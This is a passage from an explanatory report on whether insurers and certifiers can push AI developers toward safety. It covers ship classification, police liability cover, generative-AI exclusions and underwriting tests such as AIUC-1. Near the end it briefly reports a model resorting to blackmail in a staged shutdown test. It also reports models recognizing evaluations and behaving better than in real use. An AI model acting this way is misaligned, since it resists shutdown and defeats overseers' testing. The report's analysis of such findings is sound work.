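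Ball would also set rules to keep certifiers independent. Certifiers need people who understand advanced AI, and many of those people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. He suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules address personal ties, but certifiers would still depend on developers for their fees.

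Weil replies that a government able to police certifiers would need the same expertise and independence that it lacked when it turned to certifiers. The bills partly avoid this problem by judging certifiers on results, since it takes less expertise to see that an accident has happened than to judge a testing method. Ohio's attorney general would generally have to revoke a license if a verified system caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, but could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. Connecticut's commissioner would have more discretion, and could revoke approval if an accident reflected a material deficiency in the IVO's work or on several other grounds, including the public interest. Under the federal bill, an IVO could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

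A more valuable license gives a certifier more reason to be careful. Suppose the license is worth $50 million in future profits and the certifier would lose it after one accident. If the certifier passes the hypothetical developer without the $10 million measure, the yearly chance of an accident is 1.5 percentage points higher, and the certifier's expected loss is $750,000 a year. An insurer that had sold $1 billion of cover would expect to pay $15 million more in claims. The developer saves $10 million a year by skipping the measure, so it could easily compensate the certifier but not the insurer.

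The comparison changes for the policies that insurers sell now. Specialist AI cover stops at about $50 million, and an insurer with a policy of that size would also expect to lose only $750,000. Insurers would judge developers more strictly than licensed certifiers do only if they had much more at stake, so Weil's argument depends on a large required minimum of cover. He concedes that for the most extreme disasters an insurer has no more to lose than a paid auditor.

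### An insurer that relies on a certifier

The two designs can also work together. Weil notes that an insurer could hire an independent evaluator, which would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. AIUC, Trout's employer, already pairs cover with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Weil thinks amending the FRONTIER Act would be enough to connect its licensed verifiers to compulsory insurance.

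A good verifier would help insurers with their main difficulty, confirming how far a safety measure has reduced the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could get access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems that few insurers could demand from a large customer. They would also have to put their findings in writing, so lawyers could not keep the conclusions out of a report, as they often do after cyberattacks.

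The insurer would still need to see the full report. The public version could leave out trade secrets and details of the developer's security and safeguards, which are much of what an underwriter needs to know. An insurer could make access to the full report a condition of cover. Fear of losing customers often stopped cyber insurers from insisting on seeing reports, but if the law required developers to insure, they could less easily threaten to go without cover.

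Legal protection for certified companies would weaken the insurer's interest in safety. Suppose Ohio's presumption meant that victims of the hypothetical developer recovered only a quarter of their losses. The safety measure would still prevent $15 million of expected harm a year, but it would save an insurer providing full cover only $3.75 million in claims. The insurer would instead have good reason to make sure the developer told the IVO about new risks and made the corrections the IVO required, because a failure could bring back the full liability. Insurance would then enforce the certifier's rules, whether they were good or bad. Connecticut's evidence rule would probably distort the insurer's incentives less, and a certificate with no legal effect would not distort them at all.

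The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed IVOs. After a catastrophe, nobody could sue one over its assessment of the model, except for death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, since a firm funded by audit fees could not pay a billion-dollar claim and might otherwise refuse the work. But an insurer that relied on a careless assessment probably could not recover its losses from the IVO.

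## Does losing cover stop anyone?

An insurer can enforce a rule, with or without a certifier's help, only if firms would rather follow the rule than go without cover, as shipowners usually would.

### Ships that lose their class

A shipowner pays a classification society, a private body of surveyors and engineers, to check that the ship meets the society's standards. A ship that passes is "in class". Hull insurers founded these societies, according to The Swedish Club's *Member's obligations with regard to classification and requirements by Classification Society*, a marine insurer's commentary on its own rules. The societies share the weakness Weil sees in certifiers, because they compete for owners' business. The club remarks that the strictest may not attract the most ships. Insurers respond by choosing which societies to accept.

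Most shipowners buy liability cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers that they own. London P&I Club's *Class 5 P&I Rules & Clauses 2026/2027* require a ship to stay in class with an approved classification society while it is insured, and to make repairs by the society's deadlines. The club can read the society's records and send its own inspector, and it can end the cover immediately if the inspector finds faults. It pays nothing for liabilities that arise while the ship is breaking these rules, unless a committee decides otherwise. At the Swedish Club, cover stops the moment the ship loses its class, and the club doesn't have to tell the owner.

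Other cover depends on class too. Bundock's *Institute Voyage Clauses Hulls 1995* quotes a wording that releases the hull insurer from the date the owner breaches the class rules or, if the ship is at sea, from its arrival at the next port. Cargo insurers use a similar standard clause. Under EFU Insurance's *Institute Classification Clause* (2001), the agreed rates apply only to cargo on ships classed by a member of the main international association of classification societies, with an exception for some coastal vessels. Anyone who ships goods on another vessel has to tell the insurer, which can set new terms. Banks that lend against a ship normally require the owner to keep it classed and insured, and nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers without liability cover. An owner who ignores a repair order can therefore lose the ship's insurance, and then its cargo, its access to ports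 and the loan against it.

International Control Services lost its cyber policy because its insurer checked a safeguard only after an attack. A ship's insurer, by contrast, relies on surveyors who visit regularly, and losing class is a definite event that the owner knows about before any accident. But governments also inspect ships in port and enforce safety conventions, so it is hard to tell how much of any ship's improvement is due to its insurer.

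### Iranian oil and the shadow fleet

Sanctions on Iran give the clearest measure of what happens when shipowners lose cover, though they had nothing to do with safety. From July 2012 the European Union barred its insurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil. Insurance Journal reported that a group of P&I clubs, most of them European, covered 95% of the world's tankers. UK P&I Club's *Sanctions Circular* (2012) told members that owners outside the EU could still lawfully carry Iranian crude between non-EU ports, but that doing so would trigger an exclusion in their cover. The ban therefore affected owners over whom the EU had no direct authority. The China P&I Club, which was not subject to the EU's rules, also refused to cover the trade. Insurance Journal's *China P&I Club to Stop Indemnity Coverage for Tankers with Iran Oil* (2012) quotes a club official as saying that members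 who went to Iran "take their own risk".

Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. The US Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) calls the insurance measures "particularly effective" because they also forced Asian buyers to halt imports temporarily. Insurance accounts for only part of the fall, since Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil that year and the United States tightened its sanctions on Iran's central bank.

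Buyers soon found substitutes. By late August, Insurance Journal reported, China and South Korea were asking Iran to deliver the oil in its own tankers, which made Iran responsible for insuring it. Japan's government offered to guarantee up to $7.6 billion in liabilities per ship, close to what the European clubs had provided. India let its state insurers offer $50 million in cover. The usual amount for a very large tanker was $1 billion, and Indian shipowners thought the offer inadequate. Saul and Neligan (2012), in *Iran Oil Liability Fears Grow as Insurance Ban Bites*, reported fears that governments would have to pay for a spill because the new insurers were untested. The substitutes did not restore the trade at once, and in July 2012 Japan imported about half as much Iranian oil as it had a year before.

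The European clubs withdrew cover because the law required it. The episode shows how much power insurers have when almost all of them refuse cover together, but it gives no reason to think they would do so voluntarily.

Since late 2022 Western governments have used the same pressure against Russia, allowing their insurers to cover shipments of Russian crude only if it sells below a price cap. Hundreds of tankers, many of them old, now carry Russian or Iranian oil with no known insurer or with one that may be unable to pay. Some ports and buyers accept this "shadow fleet". Tankers that leave the established insurance clubs are also no longer inspected by them, so losing cover has probably made accidents more likely and left less money to pay for them.

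Substitute cover can be worth buying even when it is expensive. The hypothetical developer would gain from buying its $50 million policy for $1 million from an insurer that did not require the safety measure, and would still gain at any premium below $8.75 million, almost nine times the policy's expected payout.

### Police forces that lost their insurance

Towns in the United States buy liability insurance against lawsuits over their police. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, interviewed more than 30 people for a 2017 article on this market, including insurers, police chiefs and lawyers. He reports in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016), that insurers help write police policies, subsidize training simulators and send people to ride along with patrols. One insurer sent representatives incognito to listen to gossip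 in bars where officers drink. Some insurers press towns to fire officers they consider too risky, and towns have responded by firing people as senior as the chief.

Often a higher price is enough to change behavior. In 2019 the police chief of St. Ann, Missouri, agreed to ban high-speed chases over traffic offenses and minor nonviolent crimes. He said he would otherwise have had to cut 10 of his 48 officers to pay for higher insurance rates, according to NCJA's *Insurers Dictating Policy Changes to Many Police Departments*. Other towns faced losing their policy altogether. After a series of scandals in Irwindale, California, the insurer threatened to cancel unless the city reformed, Connecticut Public (2019) reported.

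Maywood, another California city, did lose its cover. Its insurance pool, run by local governments, had given the city a plan to improve, according to Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?*. In June 2010 the pool ended the city's liability and workers' compensation cover, citing the number of claims against the police and the city's failure to hire a permanent manager. The city closed its 60-member police force at the end of that month. "Nobody will insure us," a councilman said in Police Magazine's *Troubled L.A. County Community Disbands Police Force* (2010), "not as long as we have the Police Department".

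Losing cover stopped the police only briefly in Oakley, a Michigan village of 300 people with about 100 reserve officers. The village's insurer ended its cover on July 1, 2014, because of lawsuits and concerns about the police. The village bought a new policy that excluded the police, and on September 9 its trustees voted 5–1 to disband the force until it had insurance (Insurance Journal, 2014). The chief found another insurer and had officers back on patrol by that weekend, without asking the trustees (Insurance Journal, 2014). The reports mention no change in how the force worked.

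The police in Hanceville, Alabama, had already stopped work when the city's insurer acted. Prosecutors charged the chief and several officers with misconduct in February 2025, and the city disbanded the force. The insurer then said it would not renew the city's policy. An official estimated that up to 90% of a town's liability comes from its police and jail, according to The Cullman Times' *Hanceville police chief search delayed as city searches for new insurance provider* (2025). The insurer later agreed to keep covering the city, but not any police force. It would review the city's new policies only at the next renewal, in July 2026, so the council decided to sell the police cars, The Cullman Times' *With no liability insurance for department, Hanceville City Council to liquidate HPD* (2025) reported. In August 2026 the city was still waiting to hear whether it could insure a new force,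 according to The Cullman Tribune's *Hanceville awaits insurance answer on possible return of police department*. The insurer kept a discredited force from returning, but for more than a year it did not take the city's reforms into account.

The county sheriff patrols Hanceville, so its residents still have police. Losing cover moved the work to a larger organization instead of ending it, as happened with small oil producers in Texas.

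### Whether insured police behave better

These cases show that insurers can change what a town does, but it is much harder to show that this reduces harm. In a University of Chicago Law School interview about his article "How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police", John Rappaport accepted that there were too few data to prove that insurance had reduced misconduct claims. A review of the article in Jotwell adds that insurers will care much less about violations that rarely lead to large payments, such as racial bias. Rappaport writes that insurers also do poorly with wrongful convictions, because the lawsuits come years after the misconduct and are too rare to predict easily.

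Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, offers one of the few measurements. Vallejo, California, belonged to a pool that set each city's contribution largely by its payroll. By 2017 the city's liabilities were 266% of the expected level, and the pool sharply raised Vallejo's deductible. Vallejo left in July 2018 and bought cover with a much larger deductible and premiums that climbed quickly. Clark compared the city with a weighted combination of other California police agencies that had followed a similar path until then. Vallejo's police then solved about 30 more violent crimes a month than this comparison predicted, nearly double their earlier rate. Complaints from the public fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations the department opened itself rose from 6 to 12.

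The result concerns a single city, and police can solve more crimes without mistreating fewer people. The complaint counts have no comparison group. Still, the study suggests that a city watches its police more closely when their mistakes cost it more, and Vallejo did not have to go uninsured for that to happen.

Insurers have the least influence over the smallest towns and the largest cities. A tiny town pays too little in premiums to justify close inspection, Rappaport explains, and the biggest cities typically self-insure, paying claims from their own funds. Some of these cities buy reinsurance against very large judgments, according to LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform*, so insurers may still have some influence over them.

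### When lost cover stops an activity

Losing cover stops ships and police forces when someone with power over them insists that they have it. Terminals insist on it for tankers, and town councils, which have taxpayers' money to protect, insist on it for police forces. A thinly funded firm that nobody asks for proof of insurance can carry on without it, because it has little of its own to lose.

Insurers also have to refuse together. The clubs that withdrew from Iranian oil covered almost every tanker, while Oakley needed only one willing insurer. And there must be no substitute for insurance, such as a government guarantee or enough money to pay claims directly.

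Even then, losing cover works as a safety rule only if the firm can get the cover back by becoming safer. An owner can get a ship back into class by repairing it, but no change to the ship would have restored cover for an owner who wanted to carry Iranian oil.

### The new AI exclusions

Insurers' treatment of AI has so far looked more like the Iranian case. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers a business when it injures people or damages their property.

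| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the cover for products sold and work completed |

CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 would each remove a shop's cover if its chatbot defamed a competitor, but CG 40 48 would leave the cover in place if a customer were hurt by following the chatbot's instructions. Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that Verisk was considering further exclusions, including one for agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself.

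The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further in policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. Its "absolute" exclusion removes cover for any claim arising from the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, whether by the customer or by anyone else, according to National Law Review. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" lets the insurer refuse a claim if the plaintiff merely asserts that AI was involved. The exclusion also applies to claims over a company's own AI policies and procedures, and over its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, according to Insurance Journal.

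An exclusion that defines AI broadly enough to include predictive text may hurt the insurer. Policyholders can argue that the exclusion is ambiguous, and courts read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

### Why a blanket exclusion rewards no safeguard

A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike. Suppose every insurer adopts one, and the hypothetical developer's $30 million customer still demands $50 million of cover. The developer loses the customer whether or not it adopts the $10 million safety measure. When insurers made the measure a condition of cover, it was worth about $31 million a year to the developer. Now it is worth only the $1.5 million it saves on the developer's own expected losses, so the developer does not adopt it.

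An exclusion can still make some companies more careful than silent cover did. Suppose a retailer's chatbot has a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million in claims, and a $200,000 fix would halve that chance. With silent cover at a flat premium, the fix saves the retailer nothing. After an exclusion, it saves $250,000 a year in expected losses, and a retailer with enough assets to pay the claims would buy it. The retailer might instead give up the chatbot. The exclusion only moves the loss back to the company, and the insurer has no say over which safeguards the company uses.

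Verisk defends exclusions as a way to keep insurers in the market. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters might "just walk away from the risk", which would leave a business that uses AI with no general liability cover at all.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

US insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before they can use it. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, CSIS reports, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April, according to the news site The Information. Approval allows an insurer to use the wording, but the insurer still has to add it to each customer's policy, usually at renewal.

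Some filings are routine. AIG told reporters that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically and has no current plans to use the AI exclusion. Lam did not know how many insurers were using the forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects them to spread quickly but says aggressive exclusions could make a policy harder to sell. No leading court case has yet tested the exclusions.

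CSIS reproduces a chart that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations "excluded". The chart overstates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. For example, claims that an AI hiring tool discriminated belong under employment insurance, so it matters little that the other policies exclude them.

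Companies that face an exclusion can also look for another insurer. In October 2026 Nick Studer, head of the insurance brokerage at Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. He said Marsh would recommend that its clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, though he accepted that AI agents create new risks that insurers and brokers will have to work out together. Marsh represents buyers and has a commercial interest in keeping cover available, but it is large enough to move a lot of business. An insurer that excludes AI could therefore lose customers to rivals that don't, whereas the P&I clubs that refused Iranian oil had no such rivals.

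Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes two more substitutes. Cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover for AI losses, though they were not written for harm caused by an AI system's outputs or decisions. A company can also set up a captive insurer to fill gaps in its other policies.

### Silent cover can fail without an exclusion

The broker Aon says more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance now covers is "silent", meaning that the policies set no terms about AI, Hindustan Times reported. This figure doesn't measure how much cover companies have already lost, because it includes only risks that are still insured.

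Silent cover is uncertain even where no exclusion applies. National Law Review gives the example of an AI tool that writes up a doctor's consultation and invents a detail that leads to a fatal misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, the malpractice policy should pay. If the software sent the false detail straight into a prescription order, the malpractice insurer could argue that no professional had made a mistake. The hospital's general liability policy excludes professional services, and its cyber policy mainly covers security and privacy failures.

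Whether insurance covers a harm can depend on how plaintiffs describe it. In February 2026, a Delaware court ruled that liability insurers did not have to defend Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, against lawsuits claiming that its platforms had harmed young users. The policies covered accidents, and the lawsuits accused Meta of deliberate design choices. An AI developer accused of designing a chatbot to keep vulnerable people talking could be denied cover for the same reason. Shavell would expect insurers to refuse such claims, since a firm controls its own deliberate choices. But losing cover can't influence the design if the developer learns of the gap only when it is sued.

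### Developers that pay for themselves

The largest AI developers can pay for lawsuits themselves, just as New York and Chicago can pay for police lawsuits from their own budgets. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to CSIS. The settlement is five times OpenAI's reported limit, so even a policy of that size would have left Anthropic to pay most of it. CSIS also says Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

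Both companies have also reportedly explored captives, which set aside part of a company's money for claims. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them since the 2010s for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive may pass some of the risk on to reinsurers, who could then ask questions. If it passes on none, the company still bears the whole loss, and no outsider can refuse to renew the policy.

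Losing cover would therefore do little to stop these developers, but they may have another reason to want it. According to Hindustan Times, specialist insurers sell them policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because even a policy much smaller than the possible loss shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and accepted some of it. Both companies plan to go public, so being refused cover could be embarrassing. But no stock exchange or major customer is known to require such a policy from them, and investors can buy the shares even if the companies don't have one.

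Developers' customers are more exposed, because developers' standard contracts leave most losses with them and few could pay a claim as large as Anthropic's. A software firm that sells an AI product to hospitals may have to show proof of insurance, and may be too small to insure itself. It could still buy cover from an insurer that has not adopted the exclusions.

### No known case in AI

No company is publicly known to have dropped or changed an AI use because it could not get cover. CSIS warns that exclusions will "undoubtedly slow" the adoption of AI if they spread, but it names no company that has stopped. It also cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey shows demand for cover, but not that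 companies would refuse to use AI without it.

The absence of cases is weak evidence that losing cover has no effect. The ISO exclusions are less than a year old, and a company that cancels an AI project has no reason to announce the cause. Hanceville's council said openly that it could not run a police force without insurance, but a business would be more likely to say that the product had not worked out. The first sign of an effect may therefore come from brokers who see which projects their clients abandon at renewal.

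## Can an insurer measure the safety of an AI system?

Unless an insurer excludes AI altogether, rewarding safeguards requires it to judge whether one system is safer than another. A few insurers already try, and their checks range from a model's error rate to how an AI agent behaves when someone deliberately provokes it.

### Insuring an accuracy rate

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered AI errors since 2018 through a product called aiSure. Usually, a company that sells an AI model guarantees its customers a certain level of performance and agrees what it will pay them if the model falls short, and Munich Re covers those payments. According to the Geneva Association (2025), Munich Re's experts first examine the model and base the price on its error rate, and the cover can pay out without a lawsuit.

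Suppose a company sells a bank a model that spots card fraud, and guarantees that it will catch at least 95% of fraudulent payments in a year. If the bank has 10,000 fraudulent payments that year, worth $500 each, the guarantee allows the model to miss 500. If it catches only 93%, it misses 700, and the policy pays for the extra 200, or $100,000. Real guarantees can be stricter. Notes for the podcast Data Science Conversations mention guarantees of 99.9% for card fraud and 100% for finding faults in solar panels.

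An insurer can learn a lot about this risk from old data. If the model caught 96% of 10,000 past frauds, it should miss about 400 in a year with 10,000 frauds. Luck alone would rarely move that number by more than 40 and would almost never push it to 500. A test on 100 past frauds is much less informative. Four misses in 100 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, so an insurer would charge far more to back the same guarantee.

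The bigger danger is that conditions change after the test. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish a change in the data the model receives, such as when the bank starts serving a new country, from a change in what the data mean, such as when criminals learn to imitate normal spending. If the model's catch rate fell to 90%, the policy would pay $250,000. Data Science Conversations mentions AI house valuations that failed to adjust when prices dropped, which cost more than $300 million.

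Munich Re protects itself by agreeing with the customer in advance on the uses for which the model is reliable. Michael Berger, its AI insurance specialist, told the AI research firm Emerj that the insurer cannot guarantee performance outside those uses. This agreement works as a small self-enforcing rule, because a company that puts the model to a new use loses the guarantee.

Several of the companies behind these guarantees have been publicly named. According to Carrier Management (2022), one is TWAICE, which estimates the health of electric car batteries. Munich Re also names Barker, which values luxury goods used as collateral for loans and pays the difference if a value is wrong; Qumata, which predicts the health of insurance applicants; and MKIII, whose model helps credit unions decide on loans. The insurer Mosaic sells aiSure cover of up to €15 million and sets the threshold separately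 for each model, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper.

These guarantees apply to narrow predictions that someone can later check. Munich Re recommends the cover for frequent, small losses, where Trout expects insurance to improve safety least.

### Cover that depends on a standard

Armilla, which sells AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests models before it insures them and declines to cover some uses. The Geneva Association reports that Armilla's policies pay legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when its output contains made-up facts.

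AIUC, Trout's employer, has published more about what it requires. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that its prices would reflect how safe an agent is, which Kvist compared to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. Its standard, AIUC-1, had 51 requirements in July 2026, when AIUC sent the full list to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. These are some of them, in shortened form, from AIUC's *Response to Consultation*:

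| Code | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A005 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| B006 | Prevent agents from acting beyond their authorized scope |
| C002 | Test the system internally before deploying changes that need formal approval |
| C010 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs at least every three months |
| D002 | Have outside experts test for invented facts at least every three months |
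| D004 | Have outside experts test how the agent uses its tools at least every three months |
| E001 | Write a plan for security breaches that names who is responsible |
| E015 | Keep logs of what the system does |
| F002 | "Implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse |

The requirements are strictest for everyday business problems. Outsiders must test every quarter whether a company's agent makes things up, but F002 requires no outside test, and companies can apparently satisfy it with documents. Some controls that sound basic are optional, such as a way for users to pause or stop the agent and a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review.

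AIUC, which counts as the outside expert, runs the tests itself and issues the certificate, while accredited auditors check the company's policies and controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British standards body's part in those audits. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, another of the auditors, adds that AIUC first helps the company find and fix gaps. AIUC therefore writes the standard, helps companies meet it, tests them against it and arranges the cover, which is the conflict of interest that Weil sees in paid certifiers. AIUC's exposure to claims on certified agents is supposed to correct for this conflict. How well it does so depends on how much of each claim AIUC would pay itself, since other insurers provide the cover.

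The voice AI company ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 that it was the first to hold a policy backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests, many modeled on real failures, in 14 categories of risk. The announcement does not include the policy limit.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the AI agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells customer service agents. If the insurance policy makes a valid certificate a condition of cover, a missed test ends the cover, just as a ship loses its cover when it loses its class. If the insurer asks for the certificate only when it sells the policy, the insured company can let it lapse and stay covered until renewal. A condition that applies all year gives the company a much stronger reason to keep testing.

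The Australian insurer QBE uses the EU AI Act as its standard. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article from aicentral, reports that QBE offers an addition to its policies that covers fines under the Act, and that policyholders must show they comply with the Act's governance rules. A company that fully complied should not be fined, so the cover seems useful mainly when a regulator disagrees with a reasonable effort to comply or finds a lapse in an otherwise sound program. Using the Act saves QBE from having to invent a measure of safety, but QBE learns only whether the customer has followed the rules, which may not address what causes losses.

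### Berliner's nine criteria

The insurance industry has a standard checklist for new risks. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982, and in October 2025 the Geneva Association applied it to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

| Criterion | What insurers want | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses that happen by chance, in a roughly predictable pattern | Without systematic checks, random errors look like built-in faults |
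| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can pay | A failure can disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and damaged reputations can be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little history and very different uses |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
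| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Policies might pay for harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows | Copyright and liability law are still changing |

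Generative AI failed three of the nine outright. The summary from the Geneva Association (2025) singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, and a Geneva Association (2026) version names the same three. By CSIS's count, five of the other criteria presented some challenge and one presented almost none. (CSIS lists loss frequency among the failures in one passage and average loss in another. The Geneva Association's summaries have average loss.)

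The scores are judgments, and the Geneva Association calls them "inherently subjective". The failing mark for average loss is probably the least convincing. Insurers cover satellites, which are expensive to lose, because they have a fair idea of what a loss would cost. They often have no such estimate for AI. CSIS reports that false statements by AI cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars in one case and led to a $110 million claim against Google in another. It also lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and a $25 million deepfake fraud, though neither involved a system making up facts. Even without those two, the range is enormous, although the Google figure is only the amount claimed.

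Older kinds of AI that classify or predict within fixed limits did much better. That helps explain why Munich Re could insure them years before ChatGPT appeared.

Better measurement could fix the problem of information asymmetry, in which customers know more about their risks than their insurer does. CSIS reports that a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market found that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and often don't know whether a customer uses it at all. Customers can also use what they know to buy cover when they expect trouble. In the Geneva Association's survey, demand for insurance was higher among companies that used generative AI often or had already suffered severe failures. An insurer that charges everyone the same price would then attract a disproportionate number of high-risk customers.

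### Whether good test results mean fewer losses

A test measures how often a system fails, but an insurer needs to know what the failures will cost. For an agent that handles n conversations a year, the expected yearly loss is

n × f × h × s,

where f is the chance that a conversation goes wrong, h is the chance that a failure leads to a claim, and s is the average cost of a claim. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations, one in 2,000 goes wrong, 1% of the failures lead to a claim and a claim costs $20,000. The expected loss is $100,000. If 5% of the failures lead to claims, it is $500,000, and the agent's test results are exactly the same. Testing can estimate f. Only experience with claims can show what h and s are.

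Tests can also miss rare failures. If a system passes all N tests, an insurer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/N. Even if ElevenLabs' agents had passed all 5,835 tests, their failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,900, or about 500 failures a year for an agent with a million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. AIUC's tests deliberately provoke the agent, so it may do better with ordinary customers, but it may also meet problems that nobody thought to test.

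An insurer can learn very little about catastrophic risk from experience. The hypothetical developer's safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%. The chance of going ten years without an accident would be 82% without the measure and 95% with it. Ten accident-free years would therefore give the insurer almost no evidence of whether the measure worked, and by then the developer would have replaced its models many times.

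Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that the evaluations AI developers publish show insurers how things might go wrong, although they are not "actuarial loss experience". When Anthropic tested Claude 4, for example, the model resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario in which it faced shutdown. An underwriter can't calculate a yearly claim rate from this result, but can ask what private information a customer's agent can read and whether anyone reviews its messages.

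There is no public evidence yet that agents with better test results cause fewer insured losses. The first AIUC-1 policy is less than a year old, so there has been little time for claims. Companies that volunteer for certification are probably also more careful to begin with, like the drivers who agreed to monitoring.

### When the insured system is not the tested one

An AI system can change in an afternoon, much faster than a ship's hull changes between surveys. AIUC lists changes that should lead a company to reassess its system, including a new model version, different instructions, new tools, wider permissions and a new group of customers. AIUC-1 requires internal testing before some of these changes, but the outside tests happen only every three months. An agent that passes in January can run on a new model from February until its next outside test in April. A supplier may also change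 the model without the company noticing, so AIUC recommends that contracts require notice of changes.

Insurers could make reassessment after a major change a condition of cover, as Weil proposes for developers. This works if somebody defines "major change" precisely enough to settle a dispute over a claim. Each reassessment also costs money, so a small company may put off a security update to avoid one.

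Test results can mislead even when nothing has changed since the test. Recent models sometimes write during an evaluation that they are probably being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized the conditions of an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then, so the results were accurate in the laboratory but badly understated emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers intended this, but a model could learn something similar in training without anyone wanting it to. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem.

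Records of real use are harder to distort in this way. AIUC recommends that companies log what an agent received, which tools it used, what permissions it had and when a person stepped in. It warns against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match what the model did. An insurer that could sample those logs would see the behavior it is insuring, but only after the agent has started work. Customers may also refuse to hand over logs full of private data.

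Export controls can prevent underwriters from testing some models. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has used them to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. An insurer in Munich or London might be unable to test a restricted model and would then have to trust results from the developer or an approved evaluator. Governments are most likely to restrict the most capable models, so insurers may know least about the models that could cause the largest losses.

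Most companies that need AI insurance didn't build the model they use. A hospital that buys a chatbot can describe how its staff use it but can't explain how the developer trained it. The developer knows its model but not what every customer does with it. Zhu observes that the same model may pose a modest risk as a drafting assistant and a much greater one inside a payment system. AIUC likewise argues that tests of the underlying model can't show whether a company has set up its own agent safely.

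Insurers deal with this in different ways. AIUC-1 requires companies to check their model suppliers. The Geneva Association says AXA XL's generative AI cover is mainly for companies that develop and run their own models, and may not apply to those that use a service such as ChatGPT. According to aicentral, HSB, the Hartford boiler insurer now part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. A small business's premium is unlikely to cover the cost of having an engineer examine its chatbot.

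### Charging for what an agent is allowed to do

Insurers may find it easier to measure how much damage an agent could do than how likely that damage is. Zhu would make an agent's autonomy a main factor in the premium. The scale runs from assistants that only give advice, through tools that act with a person's approval, to agents that control machinery. AIUC suggests recording the number and value of the transactions an agent can make, how fast it can make them, and how long the company would need to notice and reverse a mistake.

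If an AI agent can issue refunds of up to $200, at most 50 an hour, and the company would notice a problem within four hours, the company could lose at most $40,000 through bad refunds before anyone stepped in. Raising the refund limit to $2,000 would raise the worst case to $400,000. An insurer can base its premium on this worst case, and offer a discount for a lower limit or faster monitoring, without knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

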